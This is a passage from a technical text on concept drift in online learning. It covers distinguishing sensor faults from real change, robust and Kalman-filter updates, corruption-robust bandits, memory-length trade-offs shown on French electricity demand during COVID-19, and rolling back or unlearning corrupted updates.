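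The argument about windows proves that a detector's estimate of a change can be inaccurate, but not that the alarm is useless, since a measured change of 5 still shows that something has happened. Researchers can check detectors in experiments against the drifts they inserted. That isn't possible in service, but people can verify some alarms by other means, such as inspecting a thermometer. The experiment didn't include an adaptive forest with its detectors switched off, so it can't show how much they contributed. It also didn't test faulty data, and a forest that retrains on its whole history would keep training on every corrupted record until somebody deleted that record. Gower-Winter and colleagues don't consider detection pointless. They want researchers to move from asking whether a stream has changed to asking where and how, which an engineer also needs to know to tell a fault from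 a real change.

*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows with counterexamples that better detection does not always give better predictions. In one stream, a new pattern appears for a single example and then vanishes. If the detector misses it, the model makes only one mistake, whereas a perfect detector resets the model twice and the model then has to relearn the old pattern from scratch. This case also shows that no single threshold is best for every stream, because a threshold low enough to catch a lasting change immediately will also react to a change that lasts for one example.

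These two results are sound, but they depend on resetting the model after each alarm. If the system kept a copy of the old model and restored it, perfect detection would do very little harm in this example. A third theorem states that the best sequence of changing thresholds does at least as well as the best fixed one. This is true almost by definition, because a fixed threshold is one of the possible sequences. The proof uses the best threshold for each part of the stream, chosen in hindsight, so it doesn't guarantee that any program can find those thresholds as the data arrive.

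Evidence for the method itself therefore has to come from experiments. After an alarm, the program of Lu and colleagues runs three models side by side on the next few blocks of data. One adapts as if the drift had begun a block earlier, one adapts to the current block, and one runs as if the alarm were false. The most accurate model takes over. The program makes the detector more sensitive if that is the first model and less sensitive if it is the third.

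In one test, on airline delays, this cut the number of alarms from 36 to three and raised the accuracy of a naive Bayes classifier from 48.6% to 58.3%. With the same detector, a decision tree's accuracy rose only from 61.1% to 61.6%, apparently because repeated resets had harmed it much less. Most combinations of detector, model and dataset improved, though a few got slightly worse.

### What to do after an alarm

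Suppose a farm thermometer suddenly reads eight degrees higher than usual. A heatwave and a broken sensor could produce identical readings at first, so engineers have to decide before they know the cause whether the model should learn from the readings.

The decision depends on how likely each explanation is and how many errors each mistake would cause. Suppose that ignoring a real change for a day causes 200 extra errors, and training on faulty data for a day causes a net 50, most of them after the repair. If p is the probability that the world has changed, learning causes fewer errors on average when 200p > 50(1 − p), or p > 0.2. The engineers would therefore let the model learn even if they thought a fault was three times as likely as a real change. If the two error counts were swapped, they should wait until p exceeds 0.8.

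Engineers can often avoid this choice by running two copies of the model, one that learns from the new data and one that does not. This roughly doubles the computing required. As labels arrive, the system uses whichever copy is more accurate, and once the engineers know what caused the disruption, they can delete the other copy.

However, accuracy alone isn't enough to identify the cause of a disruption. As in the frost example, the copy that learns will soon do better on faulty readings too, so the system should use it while the fault lasts but keep the other copy for after the repair. Lu and colleagues' program selects among candidate models only by recent accuracy, so it would discard the model that the farm will need again.

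### Limiting the influence of surprising data

Robust updates shrink the influence of any observation that lies far from the prediction. For the model that estimates the average temperature, with a step size of 0.01, the update becomes

new m = m + 0.01 × w × (x − m)

where the weight w depends on the size of the surprise, |x − m|. The ordinary update has w = 1. A capped update treats any surprise above a limit, say 15 degrees, as if it were exactly 15, so w = 15/|x − m| for large surprises. A third rule uses

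w = 1 / (1 + (x − m)²/15²)

which makes the most extreme readings count least of all. The table compares the three rules when the true average is 10 degrees and a program writes −999 for missing readings. The last column gives the number of readings that each rule needs to come within one degree after a real and lasting rise of 30 degrees, for instance because the farm has moved the thermometer into a heated greenhouse.

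| Update | Shift after one reading of −999 | Shift after 500 such readings | Readings to adapt to a real rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.1 degrees | 1,002 degrees | 339 |
| Capped | 0.15 degrees | 75 degrees | 370 |
| Shrinking weight | 0.002 degrees | 1.1 degrees | about 540 |

Capping works very well against a single absurd reading and delays adaptation only slightly. It is much less effective against a long fault. After 500 bad readings, the capped estimate is −65 degrees and needs 670 clean readings to come back within one degree, almost as many as the 688 that the ordinary update needs. Normal readings are far from −65, so the cap limits their effect too and slows the recovery. The third rule practically ignores the fault but takes about 60% longer than the ordinary update to adapt to a real change.

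None of these rules helps against a small, persistent fault. A reading that is two degrees too high still has a weight of 0.98 under the third rule, so the model learns the error almost as fast as it would without the rule.

### Filters that separate bad readings from changes

A Bayesian filter tracks both an estimate and its uncertainty, and uses the uncertainty to decide how far to move. In the simplest Kalman filter, a type that the next section applies to electricity demand, the update is

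new m = m + G × (x − m), with G = P/(P + R)

P is the variance of the estimate, and R is the variance of the noise in a reading. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, R is 25. With P = 0.25, G is about 0.01, so each reading moves the estimate by about 1% of the surprise.

R and P can be adjusted separately. Raising R for a suspicious reading makes the filter robust, because that reading then counts for less. The filter becomes adaptive if P is raised after a suspected change, since all the following readings then count for more. With P = 25, G is 0.5 and the next reading moves the estimate halfway to that reading. Gerardo Duran-Martin's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025), develops both adjustments within one framework. For robustness, it divides R by a weight like the one in the third rule above. For adaptation, the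 filter can keep several hypotheses about when the last change occurred, each with its own estimate, and give more weight to those that predict the new data well.

For example, suppose that one reading in 100 is bad for a temporary reason, that a lasting change begins at one reading in 10,000, and that both explanations predict the surprising values equally well. After one surprising reading, an isolated error is 100 times as likely as a change, so the filter should barely adjust its estimate. After two in a row, the explanations are equally likely, because two independent errors also have a probability of one in 10,000. After three, a change is 100 times as likely, and the filter should adapt quickly. Robustness therefore delays adaptation by two or three readings, a far shorter delay than with a fixed rule that treats every large surprise as an error.

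But this reasoning only separates brief disturbances from lasting ones, and a broken sensor can be as persistent as a change in the climate. If lasting faults are as common as lasting changes and produce the same readings, both explanations remain equally likely however many readings arrive from the same source.

### Guarantees for a limited amount of corruption

Some algorithms come with a proof that a limited amount of bad data can do only limited harm. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced an influential guarantee of this kind for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several actions and finds out only the reward of the one it chose, as when a website picks an advertisement. In the paper's setting, an opponent can alter the rewards, and the total corruption C is the sum, over all rounds, of the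 largest change to any action's reward in that round. With rewards between 0 and 1, a fault that affects 500 rounds has a C of at most 500.

Their algorithm doesn't need to know C in advance. Without corruption, its regret compared with always choosing the best action is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. With corruption, the regret grows in proportion to C. They also proved that an algorithm that is optimal on clean data can't avoid this linear growth.

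The algorithm runs several copies of a learner at different speeds. In each round it picks one copy at random, picking slower copies less often. A copy picked once every 500 rounds is exposed, on average, to about one unit of a total corruption of 500, so the corruption can hardly mislead it. The fast copies make the learner efficient on clean data. When a slow copy has enough evidence to rule out an action, the faster copies must drop that action too, which corrects the learner after corruption.

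In the original bound, the penalty for corruption is also larger when the best actions are nearly equal. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) removed this dependence. In its bound, corruption adds a separate term proportional to the number of actions times C. For ten actions and a C of 500, that term is on the order of 5,000, whether the stream has 100,000 rounds or ten million. The average loss per round from a single fault therefore approaches zero over a long stream. If a sensor is wrong in a fixed share of all rounds, C grows with the stream and the bound no longer guarantees this.

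These theorems assume that the uncorrupted rewards come from a source that never changes. If customers' tastes change permanently, the new rewards count as corruption, and C keeps growing for as long as the new tastes last. The protection against corruption then limits the influence of data the learner should learn from. The guarantee is useful when engineers know that the source is stable and the data are occasionally corrupted, but it doesn't help them determine whether that is the case.

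### Evidence from outside the stream

A second sensor is often the simplest way to tell a sensor fault from a real change. Suppose farm temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, while the difference between two neighbouring thermometers has a standard deviation of only 0.5. To detect a two-degree shift in one thermometer at three standard errors, engineers need 57 independent readings from that thermometer alone, but just one reading of the difference. The comparison also helps identify the cause, since a heatwave raises both readings while a miscalibrated thermometer changes only its own. With three sensors, the odd one out is probably the broken one, provided the sensors fail independently. If all three send their data through the same program, one bug can corrupt all the readings in the same way, so they still agree.

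Data validation looks for patterns that real events are unlikely to produce. A program can check whether values have the right type and lie in a possible range, whether the share of missing values has jumped, and whether a sensor has sent exactly the same number for hours. It can also check timestamps and units, and look for duplicate records. Where a change occurs can also help distinguish a fault from a real event. If listening times fall to zero only for people who have installed the newest version of a music app, a bug is a much better explanation than a sudden change in listening habits.

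Checks on fixed ranges miss faults that produce plausible values. The validation system that Shankar and colleagues describe therefore summarises each new block of data and compares the summary with those of earlier blocks. These statistical comparisons also cause false alarms. At a rate of 0.1% per feature per day, 10,000 features would produce about ten a day. Engineers can keep the number manageable by grouping related features and blocking training only when many of them change together. But the comparisons can also flag a genuine change in behaviour, so a failed check is strong evidence of a fault only when the data contain impossible values or the engineers can trace the cause.

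When the inputs pass every check, it helps to have trusted labels, which are outcomes that somebody has confirmed independently. For example, a farmer might look for frost in the morning, or a bank investigator might phone a customer. If the recorded labels disagree with the trusted ones, the labelling process is at fault and the model shouldn't train on the recorded labels. If they agree and the inputs are sound, but the old model has become less accurate, the world has probably changed and the model should learn from the new data. A few dozen trusted labels are often enough to reveal a large fault. If a bug has swapped 20% of the labels, a random sample of 30 would contain about six wrong ones, and the chance of it containing none is less than 1%.

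Engineers can combine these sources to check new data in a holding area. The model continues to make predictions during the checks and trains only on data that pass. The waiting time works like a label delay, so it should be short for streams that change quickly. After an alarm, the system can hold data for longer or train only the second copy of the model.

Deliberate poisoning makes every kind of evidence less reliable, because an attacker can choose data that pass the checks and resemble a genuine change. Defences include limiting how much any one source can influence the model, comparing sources that a single attacker is unlikely to control, and keeping trusted labels separate from the public stream. If engineers keep older versions of the model and records of the data behind each update, they can undo the damage from an attack they discover late.

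## How fast to adapt: theory and French electricity demand in 2020

Once engineers are sure that a change is real, they still have to decide how quickly the model should discard old data. Theory gives a simple formula for the trade-off between noisy estimates and outdated ones, and French electricity demand in 2020 is a good case for studying it. Demand fell abruptly when the country went into lockdown in March, and researchers have since used the same public records to test many ways of adapting. Most of these studies share a co-author, Yannig Goude of the electricity company EDF, so they aren't fully independent.

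### Regret against a moving target

Ordinary regret, which compares a learner with a single fixed strategy, is too lenient a standard after a lasting change. Dynamic regret instead compares the learner with a sequence of parameters u(1), u(2), … that may change at every step:

dynamic regret = (learner's total squared error) − (total squared error when u(t) makes the prediction at each time t)

If the sequence could move freely, it would fit every outcome perfectly, including the noise, and no learner could come close. Bounds on dynamic regret therefore include the path length, the total distance that the parameters in the sequence move:

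P = |u(2) − u(1)| + |u(3) − u(2)| + … + |u(T) − u(T−1)|

If the average temperature on a farm rises from 10 to 12 degrees, a sequence that follows it has a path length of 2, whether the rise takes a night or a year. If the temperature then returns to 10 degrees, the path length is 4.

### What a memory length costs

Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, proved a bound for a program that combines several inputs into one forecast. The program has d adjustable weights. Before each forecast it finds the weights that would have given the smallest squared error on past data, with recent examples counting more. If it makes T forecasts with a memory length of h, its dynamic regret is at most about

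dT/h + hP

plus smaller terms, with constant factors left out.

The term dT/h is the error from estimating with little data. A memory of h examples leaves some noise in every weight, which adds roughly d/h to the squared error of each forecast. The term hP is the error from using old data. After the right weights move, the program needs on the order of h new examples to replace the old ones, so each unit of movement adds about h to the total error.

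The sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, at h = √(dT/P). Suppose d = 8, T = 746 and P = 1, and all constants are 1.

| Memory length h | Cost of noise, dT/h | Cost of old data, hP | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 298 | 20 | 318 |
| 77 | 78 | 77 | 155 |
| 300 | 20 | 300 | 320 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 1,006 |

A memory twice or half the best length raises the sum by only 25%, so an approximate choice is good enough. But even that requires some idea of P, which depends on how far the right weights will move over the rest of the stream, and nobody knows this when a lockdown begins. The best memory length is 77 if P is 1 and 19 if P is 16. If P is 0, the longest available memory is best.

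The constants depend on how large the data and the weights can become, so the formula describes how the best memory length varies with the amount of change but doesn't give that length in days. The proof also assumes that the weights stay within a fixed range, which forgetting alone does not ensure.

Other work finds the same trade-off. In *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024), the penalty for forgetting is proportional to d × ln(1/γ), where γ is the forgetting factor. For long memories, ln(1/γ) is nearly 1/h, so this penalty matches the error from noise described above. *Trading-Off Static and Dynamic Regret in Online Least-Squares and Beyond* (2019) shows that choosing the best forgetting factor requires a limit on the path length. Without one, engineers can choose a factor that suits either a fixed target or a moving one, but it will do worse on the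 other.

### Running several memory lengths at once

Engineers can avoid choosing a single memory length by running several copies of the program with different lengths and giving more weight to those that have recently been useful. Researchers call each copy an "expert" and the method "expert aggregation". Because a moderately wrong memory length makes predictions only slightly worse, a few copies can cover a wide range. For example, fifteen lengths, each about 1.5 times the one before, extend from 20 to 5,000.

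Wang and colleagues weight the copies by a rule called MLpol. After each outcome y, it adds

2(ŷ − y)(ŷ − e)

to an expert's score, where ŷ is the combined forecast and e is the expert's own. This amount is positive if more weight on that expert would have moved the combined forecast towards the outcome. In the next round, each expert with a positive score gets a weight proportional to it, and the others get none.

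Suppose an expert with a short memory forecasts a demand of 56 gigawatts and one with a long memory forecasts 61. Their scores are 10 and 40, so their weights are 20% and 80% and the combined forecast is 60. The actual demand is 54, so the combined forecast is 6 gigawatts too high. The short-memory expert gains 2 × 6 × 4 = 48 points and the other loses 2 × 6 × 1 = 12. Their scores are now 58 and 28, which raises the short-memory expert's weight to 67%. Large errors change the scores most, so the weights can shift within days of an abrupt change.

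With N experts, the total squared error of the combination exceeds that of the best single expert by at most a constant times √(NT), so the average excess per forecast shrinks towards zero on a long stream. Together with the range of memory lengths, this gives a bound of about √(dTP), plus that excess, without knowledge of P. *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction* (2026) obtains a similar bound, also with two layers of programs. Like the guarantee for adaptive conformal prediction, these bounds limit only the total error, not the errors just after a change.

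### An additive model of French demand

Electricity is expensive to store, so supply must match demand at all times, and producers rely on forecasts to plan. EDF, the main French provider, forecasts demand with a generalised additive model, which adds up the separate effects of the weekday, the time of year, the temperature, the demand one day and one week earlier, and the long-term trend. Some effects are multiples of an input, while others, such as the effect of temperature, are smooth curves fitted to past data.

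In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020), EDF researchers examined how to adapt this model. They built 48 models, one for each half-hour of the day, and trained them on data from January 2012 to August 2019. They then tested the models on the months before the lockdown, on its first month (16 March to 15 April 2020), and on 16 April to 7 June. They used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so forecasts made in real time would have been somewhat less accurate.

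The lockdown lowered demand and made the daily pattern on weekdays resemble a Saturday's. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues, 2023) reports that the level and shape of daily demand also changed in Portuguese data. The same temperature and weekday now corresponded to a different demand, which is concept drift.

The frozen French model's average error rose from 1.39% of demand before the lockdown to 4.83% in the first month, then fell to 3.12%. The error fell even though the model wasn't being updated, perhaps partly because its inputs include demand from the previous day and week, which by then was lower too.

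### Letting the model change

A few weeks of lockdown provide too little data to relearn every curve. Obst and colleagues therefore kept the shape of each effect and multiplied it by an adjustable factor, which left only ten numbers to update. A Kalman filter, whose simplest form appeared in the farm example, adjusts these factors after each outcome:

new factors = old factors + G × (demand − forecast), with G = P f / (fᵀP f + σ²)

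Here f is the list of current effects, σ² is the variance of the noise, and P is now the matrix of uncertainty about the factors, not the path length. When P is large, a forecast error changes the factors a lot. Each new observation reduces the uncertainty, and the filter then adds a matrix Q, called the state noise:

new P = P − G fᵀP + Q

Q represents the expected size of the day-to-day changes in the factors. If Q is zero, the filter treats the factors as constant and gives every past day equal weight. The data went back about 3,000 days by the time of the lockdown, so if the filter started with the first of them, the first month of lockdown made up only about 1% of its data. This explains why its error that month was 4.81%, almost the same as the frozen model's 4.83%.

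With Q above zero, the uncertainty stops shrinking and the filter keeps a limited memory. For a single quantity and a small Q, G settles near √(Q/σ²). In the farm example, where σ² is 25, a Q of 0.0025 gives a G of about 0.01, the same as a forgetting factor of 0.99. For French demand, setting Q above zero reduced the first month's error from 4.81% to 3.66%. Obst and colleagues chose Q to fit the training data, which ended in August 2019 and contained no comparable shock, so the filter was presumably set for slow change.

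They also tried inserting a break by setting Q equal to the filter's initial uncertainty on the first day of the lockdown only. For a single quantity, G then jumps to 1/2 and falls to 1/3, 1/4 and so on over the following days. After ten days, the new data have 10/11 (91%) of the weight. The table gives the average error in per cent.

| Forecast | Before lockdown | First month | 16 April to 7 June |
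|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen additive model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter, no change assumed | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Exponential forgetting | 1.26 | 3.94 | 1.97 |
| Kalman filter, change allowed | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| No change assumed, break inserted | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
| Change allowed, break inserted | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Italian adjustment | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Italian adjustment, then French data | – | 2.81 | 1.72 |
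| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Combination without the Saturday model | 1.28 | 3.01 | 1.44 |
| Combination with the Saturday model | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

With a break at the date of the change, it hardly mattered whether the filter also allowed for gradual change. Knowing that date helped the forecasts more than a good setting for the filter's usual speed of adaptation did.

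But the choice of date involved some hindsight. The lockdown officially began at midday on 17 March, and Obst and colleagues put the break on 16 March because consumption had already changed by then. An operator at the time would have known that a lockdown was coming but had to decide at once whether it justified a break. An unnecessary break would have discounted years of valid data.

### Italian data and a Saturday model

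A break makes the filter ready to learn, but at first it has little data to learn from. On the first two days of the lockdown, the filter with the break had a root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 2,674 megawatts, not much lower than the frozen model's 3,005.

Italy had gone into lockdown on 9 March, a week before France. Obst and colleagues built a similar additive model for Italy and trained it further on Italian data from 28 February onwards. They then multiplied the changes in its coefficients by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added them to the French model's coefficients. This reduced the error on the first two days to 1,984 megawatts, before the model had been trained on any French lockdown data.

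The advantage did not last, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. From 16 April, the Italian adjustment had an error of 6.09%, almost twice that of the frozen model. Further training on French data reduced the error to 1.72%. Data from another country can thus help a model through the first days, provided that local data soon replace them.

*Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models* (2023) applies a related idea within France, combining additive models and Kalman filters fitted to some local networks to forecast demand in others. The combined forecasts compared well with those from classical models fitted separately to each network, especially during the first lockdown.

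Further training on French data significantly changed only the coefficients that link current demand to earlier demand. Demand normally rises from Sunday to Monday, but during the lockdown the days became more alike. As a result, the coefficient for Mondays fell the most, while the one for Saturdays rose.

Finally, the researchers combined 12 forecasts with the same aggregation rule as the later study. For one of them, they used the frozen model and treated every day as a Saturday. On its own, this forecast had an error of 6.09% in the first month, but including it reduced the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

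Most of the other models forecast too much demand at the start of the lockdown, and a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest forecast in it. The Saturday model helped because it forecast too little. If demand is 54 gigawatts and the other models forecast 57, adding a forecast of 50 with a weight of 40% gives a combined forecast of 54.2. Without the Saturday model, the combination did worse in the first month than its best member, the filter with both change and a break. Once the other models had adapted, including the Saturday model raised the error slightly, from 1.44% to 1.49%.

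The Saturday model also relied on some hindsight, since the researchers added it after noticing how closely lockdown days resembled Saturdays. An operator could have noticed this too, but only after a few days of lockdown.

### Several memory lengths on the same country

Wang and colleagues dealt with the shared overestimates differently. Each of their experts applies its own weights to a set of base forecasts and adds a constant. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so the result can be lower than every base forecast. If all the base forecasts are 3 gigawatts too high, a constant of −3 gigawatts corrects them.

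The researchers forecast the average demand of each day from January 2019 to mid-January 2021, 746 days in all. They trained seven base models, including an additive model, two neural networks and two ensembles of trees, on data from 2012 to 2018 and did not update them afterward. They then added 16 experts that corrected the base models, 15 with memory lengths from 20 to 5,000 days and one with unlimited memory. The aggregation rule combined all 23 forecasts. The researchers chose the settings on data from 2018 and earlier and gave the program no lockdown dates. Like the 2020 study, this one used measured temperatures.

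The table gives the root mean square error in megawatts for daily averages, so the figures aren't comparable with the half-hourly errors above.

| Forecast | Before lockdown (441 days) | Lockdown (56 days) | Afterwards (249 days) | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen additive model | 947 | 3,201 | 1,076 | 1,298 |
| Base models combined | 691 | 2,453 | 907 | 1,004 |
| Correcting expert that never forgets | 737 | 3,212 | 879 | 1,163 |
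| Best single memory length, chosen in hindsight | 658 | 1,168 | 585 | 688 |
| Base models and correcting experts combined | 623 | 1,086 | 579 | 656 |

The full method reduced the overall error by 34.7% compared with combining only the base models. The reduction was 9.8% before the lockdown, 55.7% during it and 36.1% afterwards. Because the overall figure is calculated from squared errors, a few weeks of large errors dominate it. The 56 days of lockdown made up 7.5% of the period but about 63% of the reduction in total squared error.

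The best memory length was about 1,000 days before the lockdown, 44 during it and 3,400 afterwards. The short memory during the lockdown agrees with the theory, but these values could only be chosen in hindsight, once all the errors were known.

Still, most of the improvement came from correcting the base forecasts, and only a small part came from avoiding the choice of a memory length. Each of the 15 correcting experts that forgot old data had an overall error between 688 and 751 megawatts alone, far below the 1,004 of the combined base models. The full method's error was 32 megawatts lower than that of the best of these experts, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to 57, so this difference could be due to chance.

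The experts also forget faster than their stated memory lengths imply, because the program adds a little uncertainty to each one every day, much like the state noise in a Kalman filter, to keep the calculation stable and responsive. An expert with a memory of 3,400 days should forget almost nothing in 56 days, but its error during the lockdown was 1,368 megawatts, against 3,212 for the expert with neither forgetting nor added uncertainty. The added uncertainty must explain most of that difference. The proof leaves it out, so the experiment is good evidence for the method but does not test dT/h + hP in isolation.

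Wang and colleagues also tried three kinds of Kalman filter that estimate the state noise as they run, each combined with the same base models. Their overall errors were between 681 and 723 megawatts, significantly higher than 656. During the lockdown, the differences could have been due to chance.

Information from outside the stream helped about as much as faster adaptation. TabICL, a large pretrained network for tables, received all past data every day and still had an error of 2,944 megawatts during the lockdown. Adding an index of government restrictions as an input reduced its error to 1,133 megawatts. Including the resulting forecast in the full method as another base model reduced the overall error from 656 to 602 megawatts.

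The gains may be much smaller elsewhere. On datasets of weather and food-delivery times, the method improved on the combined base models by only 0.30% and 0.24%. The base models there made nearly identical errors, with average correlations of 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.43 for French demand, so new weights could correct little. Neither test is known to have contained a shock like the lockdown, and this may also explain the small gains.

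### The energy crisis of 2022–2023

France provided another test two and a half years later, when energy prices soared, many nuclear plants were out of service and the government asked people to save electricity. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, found that from 10 October 2022 to 1 March 2023 demand was 10.6% lower than expected for the temperature and season. A statistical search for changes between 2018 and 2023 ranked the start of this period and the start of the first lockdown as the two most important. But the search used data from after each date, which a forecaster at the time would not have had, and demand had already begun to fall in early September. A forecaster that autumn would have found it much harder to decide where to insert a break than in March 2020.

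The researchers compared forecasts for September 2022 to February 2023 made with and without data from the mobile network operator Orange. They used the phone data to calculate, among other things, an index of how many people were at work. Viking is one of the filters that estimate their own state noise. The table gives the average error in per cent.

| Forecast | Without phone data | With phone data |
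|---|---|---|
| Frozen additive model | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Kalman filter, no change assumed | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Kalman filter, change allowed | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Viking | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Combination of forecasts | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Allowing the model to change reduced the frozen model's error by 1.6 points, while adding the phone data alone reduced it by 0.2. As in the lockdown, a filter that assumed no change improved the forecasts much less than one that allowed change. None of these forecasts needed a break date.

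Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting time series with constraints*, reached 1.5% on the same test without phone data. Like Obst and colleagues, they multiplied the effects of an additive model by adjustable factors. They modeled each factor's change over time with a smooth curve instead of a filter, penalized rapid change, and recalculated the curves as new data arrived. They set the penalties on data from April and May 2020, rather than the months just before the test, to include a shock in the tuning data. This is sensible because settings chosen in quiet years tend to make a model adapt too slowly, but it requires a record of an earlier shock, which forecasters did not have in March 2020.

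Adaptation does not remove other sources of error, especially errors in the weather forecasts. In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) used real weather forecasts to predict French demand 24 hours ahead with an additive model and Viking. In 2024, the root mean square error was 1,000 megawatts with the best single weather forecast and 957 megawatts with a simple average of the demand forecasts based on three different weather forecasts.

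All these French results come from experiments on past data. Agdas and Barooah (2020), in *The COVID-19 pandemics impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply*, studied forecasts that grid operators actually issued, comparing official day-ahead forecasts with hourly demand in three American states. Errors rose in New York and Florida after the stay-at-home orders. By May they were back to earlier levels in New York but not in Florida. California's unusually poor forecasts in 2019 ruled out a useful comparison there. The study does not establish whether New York's forecasts improved because the operator adjusted its models or because demand became easier to predict.

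## What happens when the disruption ends or returns

A model that has adapted to a disruption becomes inaccurate again when the disruption ends. Repairing a thermometer changes the relation between its readings and frost, just as the fault did, so the repair is a new concept drift for a model trained on the faulty readings. Sculley, Holt and colleagues describe the general case in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. A model adapts to a miscalibrated input, and when somebody silently corrects that input, the model's performance suddenly changes. The sorting robot's second drop in performance, when its lamp came back on, had the same cause.

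### How large the second drop is

Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees too high for n readings, and a model estimates the farm's average temperature with a forgetting factor α. The weights worked out earlier make the estimate 2 × (1 − αⁿ) degrees too high when the thermometer is repaired, and each clean reading after that multiplies the error by α. The table compares this model at α = 0.99 with one that gives equal weight to all its data and had 10,000 clean readings before the fault. The figures ignore random variation.

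| Faulty readings | Error at the repair, α = 0.99 | Clean readings to get within 0.1 degrees | Error at the repair, equal weights | Clean readings to get within 0.1 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 65 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 69 | 1.00 | 230 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 500 | 1.99 | 298 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2.00 | 299 | 0.67 | 85,000 |

The length of the fault matters for the fading model only up to a few hundred faulty readings, because by then the model has lost almost all of its old state. The equal-weight model has a serious second drop only after a long fault.

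Adapting to a fault reduces total error only if the fault lasts long enough (here, more than about 160 readings). A frozen model is two degrees wrong throughout the fault and right afterwards, so its errors add up to 1,000 degrees over a fault of 500 readings. The fading model's errors add up to about 199 degrees during the same fault and another 199 after the repair. For a fault of 50 readings, the totals are 100 degrees for the frozen model and 158 for the fading one. In each case, half of the fading model's error comes after the repair, and engineers can avoid that half if they have a better model ready by then.

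### Restoring a saved copy

The obvious model to use after the fault is a copy saved before it. If the true average hasn't changed since then, this copy is accurate from the first clean reading, while the current model needs 298 clean readings to recover. But suppose the true average also rose at the start of a 500-reading fault, perhaps because the season changed. The saved copy doesn't reflect this rise, while the current model has learned it along with the thermometer's error.

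| Real rise in degrees | Clean readings the saved copy needs | Clean readings the current model needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 298 |
| 1 | 230 | 298 |
| 2 | 299 | 297 |
| 3 | 339 | 297 |

Restoring a saved copy of the model is faster than letting the current one recover, as long as the real change is smaller than the error the model learned from the fault. After a large and permanent change, the saved copy is useless. Engineers who can't tell which case they are in can run both models and compare them on clean data. If the models' predictions differ by 2 degrees and the readings have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, 68 clean readings give a 95% chance of choosing the right model, provided one of them is right.

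If engineers restore the model from a saved copy, that copy must date from before the fault began. The fault may have gone unnoticed for a long time, and a system that keeps only its latest copy will probably have overwritten the clean one before anyone notices. Engineers also need to restore the optimiser state, the normalisation statistics and any replay buffer, since the fault can corrupt all of these.

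Some large systems restore earlier models automatically. *Ekko* (2022) describes a recommender that serves more than a billion users a day and delivers model updates in 2.4 seconds, so a harmful update can reach users almost at once. The system monitors measures of service quality and rolls the model back when it detects that biased updates are lowering them. Rollback protects against faults that lower these measures, but not against wrong labels that make a bad model score well on them.

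If engineers train only a second copy after an alarm, as described earlier, they can return to the untouched original after the repair. In the example with 500 faulty readings, this would cut the fading model's total error from 397 to 199 degrees. However, the original has already learned from any faulty data that arrived before the alarm. It also misses any real change during the event, just as a saved copy does.

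When the fault is a known and reversible distortion, engineers can reintroduce the original input gradually. Sculley and colleagues suggest continuing to use a frozen version of an input signal until engineers have checked the new one. On the farm, a program could add two degrees to every reading from the repaired thermometer, so that the model keeps receiving the kind of input it has adapted to, while another copy trains on the correct readings. For a camera that has lost detail in the dark, the program could do this only by darkening the new images in the same way.

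### Removing the bad examples

Restoring an earlier copy of the model also discards everything it learned from good data during the fault. For instance, if a bug affected only one version of an app, most of the day's data were sound. Ideally, engineers would remove only the influence of the bad examples.

For some models they can do this exactly. An average depends only on a sum and a count. If 10,000 clean readings average 10 degrees and 500 faulty ones average 12, the sum is 106,000 and the estimate is 10.1. Subtracting 6,000 from the sum and 500 from the count gives exactly 10 again. Least squares, which finds the weights w with the smallest total squared error, works the same way. The program keeps two sums over all examples,

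A = Σ x xᵀ and b = Σ y x, with w = A⁻¹b

where x is the list of inputs and y the outcome. It subtracts the bad examples' terms from both sums and recomputes w. The result is the same as if the model had never trained on those examples. With forgetting, the program must first multiply each term by the weight it still has. It doesn't even need the individual examples if it has stored separate sums for each day or each sensor. *Distilled Datamodel with Reverse Gradient Matching* (2024) describes this approach and a similar one for decision trees, which stores statistics at every node so that a deletion requires rebuilding only the affected branches.

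The effect of bad data can't be subtracted from an ordinary neural network in this way, because later updates build on the bad ones. Exact methods of removing it generally rely on simpler models and do not scale to large networks, according to *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026). One compromise is to split the data into parts, train a separate network on each and retrain only the networks whose part contained bad data. This works well if each part covers one period or one sensor. If the program assigned examples to parts at random, a fault that corrupted 500 examples would put bad data in practically every part.

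Approximate removal can be much faster than retraining. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) compared five methods for correcting an image classifier after somebody has identified the wrong labels. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs with real labelling errors, all five came close to the accuracy of full retraining in about a tenth of the time. The best method depended on the kind of labelling error, which engineers may not know. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) proposes a method for when the original data are no longer available. The method uses a substitute dataset to estimate how the corruption changed the network's weights, then subtracts that change.

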